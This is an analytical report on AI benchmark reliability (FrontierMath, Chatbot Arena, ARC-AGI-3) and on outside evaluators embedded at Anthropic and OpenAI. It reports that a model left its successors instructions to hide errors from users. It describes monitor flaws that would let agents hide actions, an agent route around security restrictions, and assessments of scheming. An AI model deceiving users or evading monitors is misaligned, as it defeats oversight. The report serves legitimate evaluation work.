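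The errors in the old answer key could also help detect leaks. A model that solves a problem correctly should get a different answer from a wrong key, so if a model's answers matched several of the errors, the key probably leaked. Epoch has the old key and could compare it with the answers models gave at the time. The check isn't conclusive, because a model and a mathematician can make the same mistake.

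In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had saturated Tier 4 of FrontierMath with a score of 98%, or 42 of the 43 problems. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. That alone doesn't make the score wrong, but better evidence of Astra's ability comes from problems nobody had solved.

### Two of 68, or five

Epoch published such a test on 1 September. Its 68 conjectures are among the hundreds of questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and all were unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, picked those he considered most interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can read the conjectures and the testing code, because there is no answer key to protect.

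In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using bigger budgets and different set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra resolved five conjectures:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
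|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The fixed run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution, because most of the money went to failed attempts. Epoch completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without solving any.

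Two of 68 is the fair basis for comparing the five models, since each had the same budget and one try. Five of 68 is closer to what Astra can do for someone willing to pay, which matters more to a regulator. But repeated attempts raise the count even if the model gets no better.

When a company announces mathematical results, it usually reports something like the five successes and leaves out the 172 failures. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that nobody can work out a success rate because companies announce only their successes. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) adds that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

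Epoch fixed its list of 68 conjectures before OpenAI released more than 700 proofs in October. By the end of that month, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in that release (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)). The fixed list lets outsiders report the share solved instead of counting only the successes that OpenAI chose to announce. They still can't compare the result with Astra's two, because they don't know how many attempts OpenAI made or what it spent.

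Even this test depended on OpenAI in a small way. Epoch used a pre-release version of Astra whose prices OpenAI had not published, so it measured spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved conjecture 1 in this run, but that attempt cost $405, which was over the $300 budget, so Epoch removed it from the score. Without the correction, the reported score would have been three of 68. The remaining flaw is that the budget meter visible to Astra showed about $140 left when it had actually spent its $300. Astra might have worked differently with an accurate meter.

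### Choosing the best of many on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no answer key either. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. If the models' strengths are *β*₁ and *β*₂, then

chance that voters prefer model 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(*β*₂ − *β*₁)).

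The site rescales these strengths to resemble chess ratings. On that scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 17 points wins about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some developers had tested several unnamed versions of a model at once and published the score of only one. To identify these developers, the researchers sampled 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked for Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the leaderboard.

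Picking the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if every version is equally good. Suppose ten versions all have a true score of 1,200, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed random error. Each score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations above 1,200, so all ten fall below that level with probability 0.933¹⁰, or about one half. The highest score is therefore as likely as not to be more than 1.5 standard deviations too high. On average, the best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations too high, and the best of 27 is about 2.0 too high.

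The number of points a laboratory gains by choosing the best of several submissions depends on the noise in the scores. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the best of ten identical models would score about 17 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22. Four other models ranked between the two identical ones, so even a 17-point gain could move a model up several places.

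### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two identical models' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. This is correct, since two identical models with this much noise would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer who tests many versions and keeps the best is exploiting that noise, so the objection doesn't refute the criticism.

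LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues claimed in one part of their paper that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena points out that the researchers chose the spread of scores in it. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require a standard deviation of 65, far more than the noise in the Cohere experiment. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of only 5.

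A later estimate falls in between. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resampled 4,676 Arena contests and found that choosing the best of 27 could add 32 to 56 points. A new model on the live leaderboard typically has far more votes than a model in that sample, so luck probably adds less to its score.

The chosen model's bonus from luck also shrinks over time. Votes cast after the developer's choice are a fresh sample, so as they accumulate, the model's score moves back towards its true level. If half the votes were cast before the choice and half after, about half the bonus remains.

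Real differences between versions persist. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that chance would produce only about 3% of the time. LMArena sees nothing wrong with developers using the site to find their best model, and if customers get that model, its higher score is deserved, though it may be best only at pleasing Arena's voters. Each extra version also gives the developer more of those voters' prompts, which it can use for training.

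Customers did not always get the model that was tested on Chatbot Arena. Meta's Llama 4 entry was, in the operators' words, "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and they said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison 2025). The operators released more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head comparisons for public review and added the downloadable version of Llama 4 to the site.

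Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the operators' first response did not address unpublished scores. He argued that those scores would help people judge how well each company builds models. If a company needed 27 tries to produce one good result, that is useful to know, even when the result is accurate.

### What Arena has changed since

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena gives each version an anonymous label, shares the results privately with the developer, and then removes the version. The developer can withdraw a version early. If the developer later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model gets enough new votes.

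Arena's rules address the Llama 4 problem, in which the model tested on Arena differed from the one released. If people can try a model on Arena before its official release, the developer must confirm in writing that this is the version it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. Arena no longer lets developers halt the testing of a public model once it has begun, and it publishes a list of retired models.

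Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena has disclosed that private testing exists but has adopted neither proposal. Readers can trust a settled score more today than in early 2025, but they still can't tell whether the developer tried two versions or 40.

Arena now depends on developers for money as well. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that it began as a university project and has become a company that evaluates models for customers including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. The Next Web (2026) describes it as a $100 million business whose rankings the same developers routinely cite when they launch models. Arena has released its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check how it calculates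 public scores, but they can't use either to recover the scores of withdrawn models.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. It puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

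The dispute over ARC-AGI-3's harness began with low scores for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% on the main leaderboard, and OpenAI investigated why in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work the game out again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

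OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness kept the private reasoning and, when the record grew too long, summarised the old material instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that the new settings were fairer because it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products.

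By the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its own developer's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here with the approximate cost of the whole run:

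| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

The memory features mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Both headline figures are the best of six runs, but the 99.9% is only slightly misleading, since all six Provider Adapter scores were above 96% and ARC Prize published them all.

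OpenAI's launch page gave the 99.9% score and described the benchmark as saturated. Many reports then compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage did this too. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement in one generation, but the mistaken comparison exaggerated it.

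### Which score to use

The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own tools, because its staff would have the same memory features. The better result also cost about $7,000 less. A company that builds its own agent software so that it can switch between suppliers may get something closer to the Standard result. Neither score is much of a guide to performance on ordinary office work, because these games have fixed rules and clear goals.

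A regulator usually wants to know the most a model can do, since someone planning to misuse it would choose the best harness available. The higher score is therefore more useful to a regulator, who would have underestimated Astra after seeing only the 62.7%. Other companies can also raise a model's score after its release. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that result for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Strands was promoting its own harness, so the claim needs an independent check. If it holds up under the same conditions, Astra's twofold lead over Opus 5 on the Standard harness disappears when both models have suitable software.

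The Standard score is generally the better choice for researchers who compare companies or track progress over time, because the conditions stay the same. But the harness discards a model's earlier reasoning, which hurts models trained to rely on that reasoning more than others, so part of a gap between two companies' models may come from this difference in training. ARC Prize accepts this disparity because it thinks a truly general AI should manage with visible notes alone.

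Disclosure worked best for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize has published both scores, the costs and its testing code, and its leaderboard labels the harness, so readers can choose the figure that fits their question. They still have to take one part of the Provider Adapter on trust, because ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that Astra carries from one move to the next inside OpenAI's system. If OpenAI changes how that system stores or summarises reasoning, a later test of the same model could produce a different score, and ARC Prize might not be able to tell why.

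## Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. These embedded evaluators would study private evidence and publish their conclusions, so a developer could keep its tests secret and still have outsiders check them. Two months later METR had wide access at Anthropic, but OpenAI's four assessors had agreed to much narrower terms.

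Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the promise on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman matched it the same day. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside a large bank because it knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a regulator sends the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and negotiate terms with them.

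At the end of September, both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and asks for less than the earlier pledge, since a company could apparently satisfy it by hiring one auditor with limited access.

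### What evaluators can learn from inside

Outside testers have usually had access to a model only when it was almost ready for release, some for less than a week and others for more than 20 business days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late and miss risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every copy of the model.

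Training records can also contain evidence that doesn't show up in the finished model's answers. OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving its future versions instructions to hide errors from users (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). A tester who could only send questions to the released model would probably never see those instructions.

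Developers worry that evaluators who see this much could take trade secrets to a competitor. METR's team at Anthropic therefore works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. Thieves can also target outside evaluators. In an August update, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

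### The terms at each company

*An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, details METR's access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies AI behaviour and tests) and Goodfire (which analyses what happens inside models). The table compares these arrangements with Anthropic's. "Alignment" here means whether a model does what its developer intends, and reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

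| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or, usually, model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited | Anthropic must approve publication |
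| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, safeguards and whether Anthropic keeps its commitments | Promised to be "comparable to an employee's" | Anthropic pays it, and the two run a joint business group |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | Selected models, training data and staff for four months | OpenAI chooses the staff and can redact evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions and records from that run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
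| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, documents and staff for six weeks | It can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text.

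Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is developing three levels of access, with METR at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level will get more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. After the current review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

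Accenture's level of access is less clear. In September Anthropic promised the consulting firm employee-like access but said the details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A month later Anthropic said publicly that its partnerships, except the one with METR, were at an early stage and had more limited access and publication rights.

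Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but it has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). An evaluator the company doesn't pay has less reason to please it, but needs other income. METR can afford to work unpaid because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. A small university group probably couldn't, so relying on unpaid evaluators would leave the work to a few organisations with rich donors.

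Goodfire will use its tools to help OpenAI find faults in training and will publish some of what it learns. This work may make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn less from it than they would from a public assessment. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

### How Apollo's assessment works

In its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo will look for a narrow kind of "scheming", in which a model tries to undermine the systems that keep it, or its successors, under control. It favours assessments that start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or refute them, as it explains in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). For scheming, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be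 able to make:

- training did not reward the model for subversion
- strong tests don't bring subversion out
- models have never attempted it while the company's own staff were using them
- the developer would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the rest. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, or up to 24 person-months, compared with about six person-months for METR's November report on Anthropic. Apollo will see relevant code and data, training results with the model's written reasoning and rewards, and versions of models saved partway through training.

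Even with this access, Apollo will find it hard to establish that models have *never* attempted subversion. Suppose its researchers examined 10,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and found no attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 attempts per million records. If the researchers recognised only half of the attempts they saw, that limit would rise to 600 per million. If OpenAI had picked the records, nobody could calculate a limit. A single confirmed attempt would refute the claim, so Apollo can disprove it much more firmly than it can support it.

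The suppressed alerts that OpenAI reported in October are the kind of incident Apollo might count as subversion. But Apollo's agreement covers only specified models and periods, so it could truthfully report that it found no subversion attempts even if one had happened a month before the covered period. Readers would need to know the dates covered to interpret the result.

Six people also can't read 10,000 long records themselves. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators struggle to inspect agents' records at this scale, and that the tools they use need testing too. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and delegated much of its analysis to AI agents. One of its members, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

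Apollo's contact with staff is more restricted than its access to data. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about a manager would probably hesitate to come forward. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Justified or not, those dismissals may make other staff more cautious.

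Suppose an engineer tells Apollo in an interview that a team switched off a monitoring tool for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds logs that establish the fact, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. Without such logs, if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat the engineer's account. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company block the publication of true accounts when no record supports them.

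OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can also request redactions of confidential material in the final reports, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It has agreed not to do either merely because the information is unfavourable. That promise would be hard to enforce when a fact is both confidential and embarrassing, but Apollo can at least explain how a redaction affects its findings.

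### Conclusions, redactions and evidence

The right to publish a conclusion isn't enough, as METR's projects show. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact.

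METR and Redwood could publish their conclusions from that pilot, but they could not independently disclose the redactions. If a weakness wasn't mentioned, readers therefore couldn't tell whether the researchers hadn't found it or OpenAI had redacted it. The researchers said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

In its November report on Anthropic, METR could disclose that material had been redacted, so readers knew to treat the affected findings more cautiously. But they couldn't check METR's reasoning without seeing the evidence.

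Suppose, for example, that an evaluator launches 500 simulated attacks and a company's monitoring system misses 60 of them. If the evaluator can publish only a conclusion, readers learn that the system has "significant weaknesses". If the evaluator can also disclose what was redacted, readers learn that the company removed the miss rate and that the conclusion depends on it. If the evaluator can publish the evidence, readers can calculate that the system missed 12% of the attacks, with a margin of error of about 3 points, and judge whether the attacks were realistic.

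It also helps if the evaluator sees what the company plans to remove. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of its own report. METR could therefore judge whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind, which the public could not do without the unredacted draft.

A company's right to approve publication can also bias the public record, even when reviewers are honest, because the company can block unfavourable reports. If Anthropic refused to let SecureBio publish a finished review, the public might assume that the work was still going on. Announcing each review in advance, with an expected publication date, would reduce this bias because readers could ask why a report was late.

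### Minimum conditions for credibility

Many evaluators had already said what terms they considered acceptable. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, came out on 18 September. It asks for:

- evaluators with full editorial control and no significant other business with the developer
- several organisations with different expertise, who can say where they disagree
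- public findings and evidence, with time-limited redactions only for critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property
- protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report
- access equal to that of the developer's highly privileged employees.

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the letter's conditions on access and publication, but they exclude model architecture, which the letter doesn't allow. The Forum makes an exception only for data belonging to customers and other third parties, and architecture belongs to Anthropic. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architecture details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, because it and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025.

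OpenAI meets one condition fairly well by bringing in four organisations with different expertise, but it has given each a different job. If Apollo concludes that training did not encourage subversion, no second team is due to examine that claim. Having two teams assess the same question would provide a check that doesn't require publishing the evidence.

The letter allows broader redactions than it might seem to. A developer could argue that details of a faster training method are both critical intellectual property and a danger to public safety, much as Anthropic did in November. The Forum's time limit would still help, because the evidence would eventually come out. A training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in three years.

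Some of the letter's signatories work for organisations that later accepted less than the signatories had asked for. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed it in a personal capacity, and Transluce then agreed to an assessment whose results on internal models it can't publish. That is compatible with sincerely supporting the letter, since an evaluator who refuses imperfect terms may get no access at all. But it suggests that the evaluators had little bargaining power, even when public pressure on OpenAI was at its height.

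The new terms still improve on earlier practice. Transluce gets six weeks, more than many earlier testers had, which should leave it time to design its own tests and fix faulty ones. OpenAI's arrangements look poor mainly when compared with Altman's promise.

### Pre-approved staff and no Slack

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors at OpenAI could read its internal Slack. She also thought only two of them could talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Outsiders need such conversations partly because they don't know what to ask for. A request for "all records of monitoring failures" won't reveal a failure that staff discussed on Slack but never recorded.

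The narrow tasks cause a similar problem. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but its first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, within which METR can set its own priorities. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts the arrangement with METR's view in October that independent researchers should ideally have the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee doing similar work has. Mother Jones isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

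None of the four assessors is due to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi notes. Such a check would be especially useful to California, which can fine developers for breaking their own published frameworks. Illinois will require a similar check from 2028. Former OpenAI researcher Mikita Balesni says he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer.

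OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and help establish good practice for the industry. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

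OpenAI is right that the field is unsettled. Chen and colleagues write that it is still unclear what a "good" evaluation is or what most needs evaluating. But the lack of an agreed standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Anthropic had a month earlier. OpenAI also had drafts to work from, since METR and the Forum had both published their proposals before the November agreements.

The promise of deeper access includes some specific plans. OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring more broadly, but the two have not agreed on the scope. If neither assessment goes ahead, or if the assessors again have to negotiate for access to Slack and interviews, OpenAI's description of the current terms as a first step will be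 hard to believe.

### Acting on a conclusion without the evidence

A company choosing between two coding models will learn little from these assessments. Even if Apollo concluded that OpenAI's models show no tendency to undermine their controls, the company wouldn't know which model writes better software. But some findings do help customers. The July pilot found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. A buyer can decide not to run an agent under an administrator's account without knowing the exact method.

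METR and Redwood did not publish the summary containing this warning until 22 October, more than ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI said it had patched the faults in its production safeguards by then, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. A careful buyer could reasonably keep the restrictions until somebody did.

A bare conclusion is more useful to regulators because they can demand the evidence behind it. If Apollo reported that OpenAI's monitoring probably misses some kinds of deception, the European Commission could ask for the relevant test results, and California could issue a subpoena. Officials would know from the report what to request, which is often the hardest part of an investigation.

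A favourable conclusion gives regulators less to go on, especially when the assessor had a narrow task. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous fault. A thorough assessor would find such a fault 90% of the time, and would raise a false alarm over a safe model 5% of the time. If this assessor finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.026,

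or about 3%. If the assessor can examine only half of the places where the fault might be, it would find the fault 45% of the time. After a clean report the chance is then still about 13%. But if that same assessor does report a fault, the chance rises to about 69%, against 82% for the thorough one. Bad news from a restricted assessment is therefore still worth acting on, while good news shouldn't reassure anyone very much.

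An official can make this kind of judgement without the underlying evidence, but only if the assessor describes what it could examine. The official also has to consider whether the developer answered honestly. In 2025 METR's reviewers had to take many of Anthropic's answers on good faith, and they warned that their methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. Direct access to the developer's systems reduces this problem, because evaluators can read the logs themselves instead of asking the developer what they contain.

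Researchers lose the most when the evidence stays private. Apollo Research argues that an independent party can examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which would make a developer's claim more credible without exposing secrets. That could work for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a developer rewarded a model for deception. It doesn't help researchers who want to measure how deception changes from one model to the next, because they need comparable figures and a description of the test.

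Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. If a company redacts those settings, other researchers can't tell where the results apply. They can still try the methods Apollo plans to publish on models whose weights anyone can download. That would show whether Apollo's tests work, but not whether its conclusions about OpenAI's unreleased models are correct.
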